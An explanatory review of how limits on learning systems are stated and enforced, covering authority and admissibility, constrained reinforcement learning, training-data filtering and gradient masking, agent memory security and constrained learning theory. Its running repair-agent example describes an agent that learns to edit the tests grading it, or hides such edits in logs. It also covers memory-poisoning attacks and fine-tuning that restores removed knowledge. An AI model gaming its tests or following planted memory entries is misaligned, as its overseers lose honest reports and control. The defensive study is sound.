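# Limits on what learning systems may learn and do, and how they are enforced

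## Authority, admissibility and the places where a limit can act

A learning system is a program whose behaviour comes partly from data or experience, so it may act differently over time even if nobody rewrites it. Self-driving cars and software agents that run on language models are learning systems. Their operators usually want to keep them within stated limits, such as a minimum distance from pedestrians or a ban on disclosing customer records. Researchers in machine learning, control engineering, formal verification and computer security study how to state and enforce such limits, but their vocabulary differs by field.

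Learning systems pose a distinct difficulty because the system under the limit keeps changing. *Governable Individuals* (2026), a proposal for robots that go on learning, points out that the classical protection mechanisms of computing guarded fixed code. Their guarantees therefore apply to something that does not learn. A tester who passes a fixed program can rely on the result until someone edits the program, but a system that keeps learning may change itself during ordinary use.

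### Who permitted it, and does it pass?

A system's authority is what it may do or change with permission from someone entitled to give it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates this with an airline. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list. The airline may want to withhold the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. Printing the list is the same operation whichever agent requests it, but only the boarding agent has permission.

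An admissibility condition is a stated test that a training example, an update or an action must pass before it goes through. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) formally defines an admissible action as one that satisfies every hard rule and whose risk is no higher than a set ceiling, both judged in the current state and context. One component determines which actions are admissible, and the component that reasons about the task chooses freely among them. By construction, the system blocks every action that breaks a declared rule and admits every action that satisfies them all. However, it cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote down, and it can admit an action that is too risky if it underestimates the risk.

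A result can pass its tests and still lack authority. *From Evidence to Effect* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a configuration file that passes every functional test, although one of the two agents that contributed to it had already lost permission to do so. Inspecting the file cannot reveal this, because the file would be identical if the agents' permissions were swapped. In the paper's 32 controlled cases of this kind, language models that could see the candidate versions but no permission records never reached the right result, but they reached it in every case once the records were added.

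Conversely, an action can stop being permissible while the agent's authority stays the same. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, considers an agent whose owner has approved it for live trading under certain assumptions about the market. The agent places an order, which passes its check and waits in a queue. The market then changes, and the evidence behind the approval no longer applies. The agent's credentials and the owner's outer limit on its powers are unchanged, but the order would fail if it were checked again. A worker process that treats the queued order as approved carries out a decision that is no longer valid. Similarly, in the benchmark of *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), the label "Authorized" makes a remembered statement eligible to support one particular later action, but separate rules on privacy or confirmation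 can still forbid that action.

Writers use "authority" in different ways. Shajari calls the currently justified part of a grant "effective authority", which makes part of admissibility a component of authority. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, use "authority" to mean the power to bring an action about, whether or not anyone permitted it. This power matters for security because an administrator with no permission to move money may be able to replace the software that moves it.

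### An agent that repairs software

One example can illustrate most of the ideas. A company runs an agent that repairs bugs. The agent receives a bug report, reads the code, edits it and runs the tests. A repair counts as a success when the tests pass. After each repair the agent stores a lesson for next time, and every few weeks the company retrains the underlying model on the successful repairs. The agent may edit source files but not the tests used to grade it, and it may not send secrets, such as passwords and access keys, outside the company.

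*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), whose example is a similar coding agent, distinguishes three things that are easy to confuse. Competence is what the agent can work out, affordance is what its tools make possible, and authority is what the surrounding system will permit on the user's behalf. The repair agent may understand that deleting a failing test makes the test run pass, and its file editor may be able to write to the test folder, but neither gives it permission to delete the test.

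The rules in the example concern what the agent does, but an operator also has to decide what it may see and how it may change. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical work without experiments, combines these decisions in a single "constraint structure". Its first part lists the channels through which the agent may take in information; the repair agent might read the code and the bug reports but not the staff's email. Another part determines which behaviours the agent may select in the present situation, and it would include the ban on editing tests. The last part states what learning may alter and what needs explicit approval. Without it, the other limits would hold only until the agent learned something that altered them. The repair agent may learn which fixes tend to work, but not a new list of protected files. Ferreira defines learning as selection within the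 admissible region, which learning cannot enlarge.

### Why a penalty is not a limit

The company might try to protect its tests by penalising edits in the agent's reward. Suppose the agent earns 10 points when the tests pass and loses 6 for editing a test. On a difficult class of bugs, an honest repair succeeds 30% of the time, while editing the test always makes it pass. Honest work then earns 0.3 × 10 = 3 points on average, and cheating earns 10 − 6 = 4. An agent that maximises its average reward will learn to edit the tests, without any malfunction, because the penalty is too small to offset the higher success rate.

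A larger penalty deters cheating only in some cases. If the honest route succeeds with probability p, cheating earns more whenever the penalty is below 10 × (1 − p), which is 7 points in this case. With a penalty of 8, honesty earns 3 points on average and cheating earns 2. On harder bugs, where honest work succeeds one time in ten, the same penalty is too small, because honesty earns only 1 point and cheating still earns 2. Any penalty above 10 would deter cheating at every success rate, provided that the company catches every forbidden edit. If it catches half of them, a penalty of 12 takes away 6 points on average, and cheating again earns 4 points against 3 for honesty.

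A limit removes the edit from the list of options before the agent compares them. The agent then picks, in Ferreira's words, "the best behavior among the permitted ones, not the best behavior overall". It earns 3 points and leaves seven in ten of these bugs unrepaired, which is a real drawback. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) draws the same contrast for robots: a penalty makes collisions unattractive, whereas a constraint that applies at every step aims to rule them out, even during learning. The limit depends on the mechanism that removes the option. If the check fails to recognise a file as a test, the agent compares editing that file with its other options, as it did without the limit.

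### Four forms of limit

Most of the mathematics in this field starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of choice under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. For the repair agent, the state includes the code and the latest test results, and an action might be an edit or a test run. A policy is the rule, usually learned, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. (Security engineers also use "policy" for written rules about who may open what, which are more clearly called "access rules".) A trace is the sequence of states and actions in one run, here one attempted repair.

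The loosest common form of limit is a budget for average cost. The designer defines a cost for each step and requires that the expected total stay at or below a figure d, or E[total cost] ≤ d. For example, the repair agent may change at most 40 lines of source code per repair, averaged over all repairs, so one repair can change 300 lines if others change few. That tolerance suits machine time or code churn but is a poor fit for other quantities. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station on the energy in its battery. If the battery holds 50 units and trips alternately need 30 and 60, the average of 45 is within budget, but the car runs out of energy on every second trip.

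A probability bound requires the chance that an individual run exceeds the threshold to stay below a small number. For the repair agent, the probability that a repair includes any edit to a test must be at most 5%. The strictest version, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists separately, requires the total cost to stay within its threshold with probability 1.

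Budgets and probability bounds are close relatives, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study with humanoid and flying robots, gives a conversion. Take a run of T + 1 steps and a tolerated failure probability δ. Charge each unsafe step 1 − δ/(T + 1), credit each safe step with δ/(T + 1), and require the expected total to be zero or less. The total equals the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so the requirement keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ. A run that goes wrong contains at least one unsafe step, and so the probability of such a run cannot exceed δ either. (Training often gives later steps slightly less weight; the bound can then fail by a small margin, which vanishes as the weights become equal.)

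The converse does not hold. A repair agent might leave the tests alone in 96 of 100 repairs and make ten forbidden edits in each of the other four. Its 4% failure rate satisfies the 5% bound, but its average of 0.4 forbidden edits per repair is eight times the matching budget.

Some rules depend on the order of events. Reading a password file and contacting an outside server may each be part of a legitimate repair, but the company fears an agent that reads the file and then contacts the server. It can write a rule over the trace that once the agent has read a secret, it must send nothing outside the company for the rest of the run. This is a safety property, meaning that any violation shows up after finitely many steps, though a monitor can enforce only some rules over traces. Limits that apply separately at each step, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle, are the simplest case. According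 to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, they are harder to learn than budgets because the policy must stay in the safe region at every step despite randomness, and engineers often leave them to an external filter.

The remaining form of limit is an authority ceiling, the most that a system may ever have permission to do. The operator sets the ceiling, and the system cannot change it. The repair agent's ceiling might allow it to read the code, write to source folders and run tests, but not write to the test folder. Below the ceiling, permissions may shrink and grow with the task. *Governed Individuation* (2026) develops the idea for agents that learn. In its design, the learned parts may influence which action the agent proposes but may never write to the ceiling or to the gate that enforces it. A ceiling can still hold when the agent's policy changes, if the gate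 works and stays out of the agent's reach, whereas a budget or a probability bound describes how a particular policy behaves and so needs fresh evidence after each change.

### Where the ideas come from

The idea of the gate comes from computer security. The US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one machine. A report written for it, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), described the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough to analyse completely. Anderson compared a Honeywell operating system of the day with these requirements. The system suspended its memory checks whenever the supervisor program ran on a user's behalf, and the supervisor, at 200,000 to 300,000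 instructions, was far too large to analyse.

Saltzer and Schroeder added principles that still recur in work on AI agents. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires, chiefly to limit the damage from an error. Fail-safe defaults deny access unless it is explicitly permitted, so a forgotten case ends in refusal. They also wanted every access checked, and were wary of systems that save time by relying on a remembered answer, such as Shajari's queued order.

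Budgets come from operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. *Constrained Markov decision chains* (Derman and Veinott, 1972) is a two-page note on the subject in *Management Science*. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) later gave a unified account of problems in which a single controller has several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and minimises one cost while keeping the others within bounds. Machine learning researchers adopted the framework and one of its tools, the Lagrange multiplier, a weight on a constraint that is adjusted during training.

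Teams of hired attackers had broken into every system they tried, but Anderson observed that even a failed attack would prove little, since the state of the system would still be unknown. The report therefore also called for formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. This required a proof that the security model was sound and program-proving techniques to show that the implementation matched the model. Showing that match is much harder for learned systems, because they have millions of numerical parameters instead of readable code.

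### From the data to the action

An operator can apply a limit at five points in the life of a learning system.

| Point | What the limit applies to | A rule for the repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One training example | No past repair that touched a test enters the training set |
| Training | The policy as it takes shape | Average test edits stay within a budget |
| Acceptance | A finished model | The model goes into service only if it keeps to the bound on a fresh set of bugs |
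| Later updates | A proposed change, such as a new lesson or tool | Any change to the list of protected files needs an engineer's signature |
| Actions | One command, just before it takes effect | Every write to the test folder fails |

Limits at each point can miss something different. An agent can rediscover a trick that is absent from its training data, because it is still rewarded for passing tests. An acceptance test covers only the model as it was on the day of the test. A check on actions works whatever the model has learned, provided the check detects the forbidden command. Li and colleagues measured the effect of such a check. Language models given structured permission records still proposed to publish in 6 of 16 cases where they had no authority to do so. A gate that compared each proposal with the current permissions blocked all six and allowed all twelve eligible proposals.

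The points also depend on one another. If the company's gate uses a learned detector to recognise secrets, and the company retrains that detector on the agent's logs, the ban on sending secrets is only as reliable as the control over those updates. The data filter has a similar weakness. It reads the same logs to find repairs that touched a test, so an agent with write access to those logs could hide such repairs.

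## Limiting what training data and parameters can teach a model

Language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across billions of tokens of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Both stages adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss, which measures how badly it predicts. An operator can therefore limit what a model learns by withholding examples, restricting which parameters an example may change, or restricting the direction in which later training may move them. An agent with a memory can also learn while its parameters stay fixed, so its operator needs rules about what it may store.

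### Screening examples before training

A data filter tests each document to decide whether a model may train on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used one to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a language model. A keyword search admitted any document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, which cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier then scored the rest and rejected those above a threshold. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search flagged, about 8% of the total.

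The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. On the harder of two question formats, the filtered models did no better than chance on the excluded biology, and their general abilities showed no decline. The team then fine-tuned the models, as an attacker might, on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, on about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid one such safeguard but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. This matters to the company with the repair agent because it retrains its model every few weeks.

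A later paper, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Its largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

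Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered data, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed medical documents. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring the model level with an unfiltered one, against 0.10 million after filtering alone. The improvement is twentyfold, but 2.09 million tokens is only about twenty novels' worth of text. (These token counts are not comparable with those in *Deep Ignorance*, which used a different model, subject and test.)

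Filtering held up worst in biology models that work on proteins instead of words. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. This lowered performance on viral proteins, and more so in larger models. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored it for no more than about $80 in computing time, even in the largest model.

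*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that data filters work best for limits on whole fields of science or engineering, and less well for limits on niche topics or tendencies such as toxicity. The review cites a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss model in which filtering was ineffective. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency needs no precise knowledge. If so, the repair company gains little by filtering out past repairs that changed a test, because editing a test takes no rare knowledge.

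### Masking the gradient

A model learns normally from any document that a filter should have removed but missed. A broader filter misses fewer of these documents but discards more useful text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name, which trains the model on every example but controls which parameters each example can change.

Training normally computes a gradient, ∇L(x), which gives the rate at which the loss on example x changes with each parameter. It then moves every parameter a small distance against the gradient. Gradient routing first multiplies the gradient by a mask. In its simplest form, the update to the parameters θ is

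θ ← θ − η · m(x) ⊙ ∇L(x)

where η is the step size, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the mask m(x) contains a 1 for each parameter that x may change and a 0 for each one it may not. Suppose θ = (1, 2), the gradient is (4, 3), η is 0.1 and the mask is (0, 1). The first parameter stays at 1, and the second moves to 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. Cloud and colleagues' general version places the masks inside the network, on the paths along which the gradient travels backwards, and allows weights other than 0 and 1.

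*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) develops a variant called selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and treats each example according to its label.

| Label on the example | Reserved part while predicting | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | On | Reserved part only |
| Clearly harmless | Off | Everything else |
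| Uncertain | On | All |

After training, the reserved parameters are set to zero, which removes what they learned. The other parameters have already been trained to work without them.

The method tolerates missing labels because of what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved part has learned to predict the unwanted subject from labelled examples, it also helps to predict unlabelled ones, which leaves little error for the other parameters to learn from. Shilov and colleagues measured this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from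 all 144 million tokens.

They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the knowledge, the same as after a strict filter, compared with 13 million after a standard method that suppresses knowledge after training. Masking added about 5% to the computation. Both models in these experiments are tiny by current standards.

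Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They gave a separate removable module to each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and one programming language, so that a single training run yields models with different permitted abilities. With accurate labels, removing a module had about the same effect as filtering. When half the training data had no labels, masking worked better than filtering. On the removed subjects, the masked model performed as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model performed as well as one 85% of the way through. Some of the masked model's remaining ability to predict virology papers, for example, is general skill at predicting English rather than forbidden knowledge.

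Masks can also separate behaviours. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world to reach diamonds and avoid ghosts, but labelled which one it had reached in only some runs. Ordinary training taught it to avoid ghosts when the label was visible and to seek nearby ghosts when it was not. With masks, the agent learned the two behaviours in different modules, and the researchers could use the diamond module alone. With labels available 5% of the time, the agent trained with masks did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels.

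### Projecting later updates

Fine-tuning can weaken earlier safety training even when every new example is harmless. One remedy is to remove the part of each update that points in a dangerous direction. An engineer first estimates a direction u in which moving the parameters would damage safe behaviour, for example by measuring which changes most reduce the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. If fine-tuning proposes the step d, and u has length 1, the projected step is

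d′ = d − (d · u) u

Here d · u is how far the step moves along u. If there are several such directions, all perpendicular to one another, the engineer subtracts the step's component along each.

For a model with two parameters, let u = (0.6, 0.8) and d = (2, 1). Then d · u = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and the projected step is d′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Its component along u is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so to a first approximation the step does not change safe behaviour. In plain gradient descent, the immediate improvement on the new task is proportional to the step's dot product with d, which is 5 for the original step and 1 for d′, so the projection reduces that improvement by four-fifths.

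Protection that holds only "to a first approximation" can fail badly, because the dangerous directions can change as the parameters move. Suppose a model has parameters x and y, the damage to safety is (y − x²)², and the model starts at (0, 0), where the damage is zero. At that point only changes in y matter, so the projection blocks y and lets fine-tuning move x. The damage is then x⁴, which is 0.0001 at x = 0.1, about 0.06 at x = 0.5, and 1 at x = 1, even though no step changed y.

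*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) derives the same growth with the fourth power of training time for models that meet three geometric conditions. In its analysis, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the training path towards sensitive regions even if the first updates avoid them. An engineer could re-estimate the directions during training, but projection alone gives no guarantee over a long run.

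### Deciding what an agent may remember

The repair agent stores a lesson after each repair, and other agents keep a skill library of reusable procedures. Either store can change later behaviour while the parameters stay fixed. Attackers can plant entries in these stores without special access. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one attack that uses only ordinary queries and another that uses a web page the agent visits. *PerMIT* (2026) cites a third, in which one untrusted tool result plants an instruction that stays dormant until a later session, so defences that examine only the current exchange are not enough. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) cites published success rates of up to about 99.8% for planting entries.

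Screening memory entries for suspicious content is difficult because the agent rewrites what it reads. For example, a stranger's bug report might say that the company has retired the tests in one folder, and the agent might summarise the report and store the lesson "tests in this folder are obsolete". The lesson looks like the agent's own conclusion, and its wording raises no suspicion. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* calls this laundering and proposes tying the authority of each entry to its origin. The lesson would then have no more authority than the stranger's report, however the agent phrased it. The agent might use it as a hint about where to look, but not as permission to delete a test.

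*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) recommends starting with narrow rules about what an agent may store. It also recommends recording where each entry came from, so that the agent can rank down or quarantine entries from untrusted sources, and using a filter to keep untrusted text from being mixed into summaries. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that only a handful of systems check authority and origin when an entry is written. Those that tie entries to their origin assume that the record of origin is trustworthy, which makes that record part of the trusted base, the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

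In the tests of *MemPoison* (2026), a check made when an entry is written to memory can use the proposed entry, its source and the existing memory, but not later entries or the task that will trigger the attack. An attacker can therefore split an instruction into fragments that each look harmless. The benchmark also includes a control that rejects every entry, which stops all poisoning but also all learning. This shows why a defence's blocking rate means little without a measure of what the agent loses. *The Price of Safety* (2026) examines that loss by comparing how defences affect usefulness and token consumption when nobody is attacking.

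### Inferring or supplying what was left out

A model may still infer a fact that was removed from its training data, because the remaining data can imply it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities, and the model could then state that the city was Paris. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) taught models facts about fictitious chatbots and then showed them sample replies. GPT-4o could infer which chatbot had written the replies, while the smaller GPT-4o mini could not. Rules about what a system may store in memory have the same weakness, since two harmless notes can together reveal a secret that neither contains.

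Both studies found this kind of inference less reliable in smaller models, which suggests that filtering may become less effective as models improve. The filtering experiments suggest the opposite, because the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. However, those experiments used models with at most 5 billion parameters, so they do not show what happens in the most capable models. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter.

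Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt is easier still. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models performed well when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, blocked this attack, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Shilov and colleagues expect masking to have the same weakness. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences for models that anyone can download, but advises against relying on it alone.

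Defenders of these methods reply that a safeguard can be worth having if it makes the knowledge more expensive to acquire. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a dangerous text could read it without the model's help. They concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can easily run thousands more, but they expect good training data to be the limiting factor. The biology texts and test questions they used came from a project that cost over $200,000. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already has a suitable dataset.

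This reply is therefore stronger when the data is scarce. It is strong for expertise that few people have written down but weak for viral proteins, because the sequences that developers remove are still in public databases. Outsiders cannot fine-tune the repair company's model, however, because the company keeps the parameters private. They can still put text into a bug report, which reaches the agent no matter how carefully the company chose the model's training data.

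## Training a model to meet stated requirements

Constrained learning makes requirements such as a maximum error rate part of the training problem. Careful choice of training data alone does not determine how often the trained model will err. Suppose the repair company uses a learned detector to screen the agent's outgoing messages for secrets. The company may want the detector to miss at most 5% of secrets and, within that limit, to raise as few false alarms as possible.

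Ordinary training minimises one average loss. Constrained learning minimises that average while other averages stay at or below set levels:

minimise E[ℓ₀(θ)] subject to E[ℓᵢ(θ)] ≤ cᵢ for each requirement i

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ₀ for the main loss, ℓᵢ for how badly the model does on requirement i, and cᵢ for the limit on ℓᵢ. Nobody can observe the true averages, so training uses averages over a sample. Researchers call this constrained empirical risk minimisation.

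Each requirement can have its own data. The company would measure false alarms on harmless messages and misses on messages that contain secrets. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, trained a clothing-image classifier that was 93.5% accurate but got every test image wrong after small, deliberate changes to the pixels. To address this, they minimised the loss on ordinary images while bounding the loss on altered ones.

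### Why a fixed penalty may not work

The common alternative is a fixed penalty, like the one on test edits. For the detector, this means minimising false alarms plus w times misses. *CG4AI* (2026), which proposes another way of training under constraints, notes that such penalties cannot guarantee that the finished model meets the requirement. Learning theory's guarantee for penalised training covers only the weighted sum.

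In some problems no weight works. Suppose that training can produce only three detectors:

| Detector | False alarms | Missed secrets | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0% | 10% | 10w |
| Middle | 6% | 5% | 6 + 5w |
| Strict | 10% | 0% | 10 |

The middle detector is the best one that misses at most 5% of secrets, but no value of w gives it the lowest sum. The lenient detector has the lowest sum when w is below 1, and the strict one does when w is above 1. At w = 1, those two tie at 10 and the middle one scores 11.

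This cannot happen in a convex problem, where a blend of two models has losses no higher than the average of the two models' losses. Training a neural network is not convex in its parameters. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, warn that such models may have no set of weights that solves the constrained problem.

### Adjusting the weight during training

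Dual ascent replaces the fixed weight with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which training adjusts. For one requirement, and writing ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ for the averages, the Lagrangian is

L(θ, λ) = ℓ₀(θ) + λ(ℓ₁(θ) − c), with λ ≥ 0

It can be derived by imagining an opponent who sees the model and then picks λ to make L as large as possible. If the model breaks the requirement, the bracket is positive and the opponent can make L as large as they like. If the model meets the requirement, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves ℓ₀. The model that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

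The dual problem reverses the order, so λ is fixed first and training then finds the model that minimises L. This inner step is ordinary unconstrained training. The value of the dual problem cannot exceed that of the original, and the difference between them is the duality gap.

As λ increases, the minimum of L rises at a rate equal to the current violation, ℓ₁(θ) − c. Dual ascent uses this rate to climb towards the best multiplier. It alternates between training the model with λ fixed and updating the multiplier with a step size η:

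λ ← max(0, λ + η(ℓ₁(θ) − c))

For example, suppose we minimise (θ − 2)² subject to θ ≤ 1, with η = 1. The Lagrangian is (θ − 2)² + λ(θ − 1), and setting its derivative to zero gives θ = 2 − λ/2.

| Round | λ | θ | Violation, θ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

The violation halves in every round, so λ approaches 2 and θ approaches 1. But θ stays above 1 in every round, so it meets the requirement only in the limit. An engineer who must stop early can set a tighter level. With a level of 0.9, θ falls to about 0.97 in the fifth round, which meets the original requirement.

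A fixed penalty weight of 2 would give the right answer at once, but the engineer would have to know that number in advance, and it depends on the loss. If the loss were (θ − 3)², the right weight would be 4. Dual ascent finds the weight automatically, but it can fail to converge if the step size η is too large. With η = 4, λ alternates between 0 and 4, and θ alternates between 2 and 0, forever.

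Training a neural network to completion in every round would take a lot of computation, so Chamon and Ribeiro updated the multipliers after each pass through the data. Their convergence proof does not cover this shortcut, but they report good results. *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) updates the model and the multipliers in every iteration, and needs only one extra number per requirement.

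Training can also oscillate on larger problems. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, trained a small network on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend. They required that its predictions barely change, on average, when someone switched a defendant's recorded gender or race. Even after accuracy had settled, the network broke at least one of these requirements in 85% of the iterations shown, so an engineer who stopped training at an arbitrary point could not expect the model to meet them all.

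### What finite data can guarantee

A model can meet a requirement on its training sample but violate it on new data. The standard guarantee in learning theory is that a learner is probably approximately correct (PAC), which means that, given enough examples, its loss is within a chosen distance ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ.

Chamon and Ribeiro extended this promise to requirements. A family of models is probably approximately correct constrained (PACC) learnable if, for every ε and δ, enough data yields a model that satisfies both of these conditions with probability at least 1 − δ:

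- It is nearly optimal: its loss is at most P* + ε, where P* is the lowest loss of any model that meets the requirements.
- It is nearly feasible: for each requirement i, its average is at most cᵢ + ε.

If the company chose an ε of one percentage point and a δ of 5%, the detector could miss up to 6% of secrets, with up to a 5% chance of a worse result. The necessary sample grows with 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many examples. The company would need that many of each kind of message, secret and ordinary. Chamon and colleagues point out that requirements on small groups are harder to impose for this reason.

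The 2020 paper's first theorem shows that requirements do not make learning harder in this sense. Any PAC-learnable family is also PACC learnable, with the same order of sample size, by solving the constrained problem on the sample. The 2021 paper qualified this with a counterexample in which the better of two models meets two requirements exactly. Sampling error always makes it appear to violate one of them, so the learner rejects it and gets a loss of 1/8 instead of 1/16, however large the sample.

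Solving the constrained problem directly is also impractical for neural networks, so the second theorem in the 2020 paper concerns the dual problem. It assumes losses that are convex in the model's predictions (though not in its parameters) and a model that meets every requirement with room to spare. It also assumes that the model family can imitate a richer, convex set of functions to within a distance ν. The solution is then nearly feasible, but its loss may exceed the optimum by an additional amount:

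ε₀ = (1 + sum of the multipliers) × M × ν

Here M limits how fast the losses change with the predictions, and the multipliers are those of a slightly tightened version of the problem. If M is 1, ν is 0.01 and the multipliers add up to 4, then ε₀ is 0.05. More data does not reduce ε₀, so the result is only "near-PACC". Using a richer model family reduces ε₀ but requires more data.

Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, removed the extra term with an augmented Lagrangian, which also charges for the square of the violation. With v = ℓ₁ − c, it is

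ℓ₀ + λv + αv²

where α sets the strength of the new charge. (Once the slack exceeds λ/2α, the formula holds the last two terms constant, so the square never punishes a model for being too compliant.) In the detector example, take λ = 1 and α = 0.1 and measure everything in percentage points. The lenient detector scores 0 + 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, the strict one 10 − 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, and the middle one 6. Training now selects the middle detector, which no fixed weight could do.

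The proof that this closes the duality gap needs fairly mild conditions, such as continuous losses and a bounded region of good, nearly feasible parameters. The full PACC result needs more:

- Sample averages must converge to the true ones across the whole model family.
- The losses must be twice differentiable in the parameters, which rules out networks with kinks in their activation functions.
- At the optimum, the gradients of the requirements that bind must be linearly independent.
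- The Lagrangian must also curve upwards there in every direction that leaves the binding requirements unchanged.

According to the paper, the last two conditions are hard to check. A network fails the last condition if it has a redundant parameter, one that can change without affecting any output. The theory also assumes that training comes arbitrarily close to the minimum of the augmented Lagrangian, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

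In the experiment on the COMPAS data, however, the multipliers oscillated much less than under ordinary dual ascent, and the final model was slightly more accurate and met the requirements better. The share of predictions that changed with a defendant's recorded gender fell from 7.6% to 1.5%.

### From the best multiplier to a usable model

Solving the dual problem gives the best multiplier, but the company needs a detector. In the example, the best multiplier is λ = 1, where the lenient and strict detectors both give L = 5 and the middle one gives L = 6. Ordinary dual ascent raises λ when training returns the lenient detector and lowers it when training returns the strict one, so it switches between the two and never reaches the middle one.

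The dual solution describes an average of the two detectors. If the company chose between them by coin toss for each message, it would miss 5% of secrets and raise 5% false alarms. Many older guarantees therefore apply only to a random choice among the models that training produced. Elenter and colleagues object that this requires storing many models and makes individual decisions harder to explain.

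A sufficiently flexible model can achieve the same average without a coin by acting like the lenient detector on some kinds of message and the strict one on the rest, with half of the secrets and half of the harmless messages in each group. Chamon and colleagues used this idea to prove that the duality gap vanishes even for non-convex losses. Their proof assumes that the set of functions contains every function that can be built this way, and that no single input has a positive probability. Real model families only approximate such a set. Elenter and colleagues, whose theory assumes convex losses, found that the largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten as they increased their network's capacity.

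Non-convex losses are hard to avoid because many requirements count errors. A small change in a detector's score can turn a hit into a miss, so the miss rate jumps instead of changing smoothly. Engineers often train on a smooth, convex substitute. But Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) point out in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* that a model satisfying the substitute can still break the original requirement or be more conservative than necessary.

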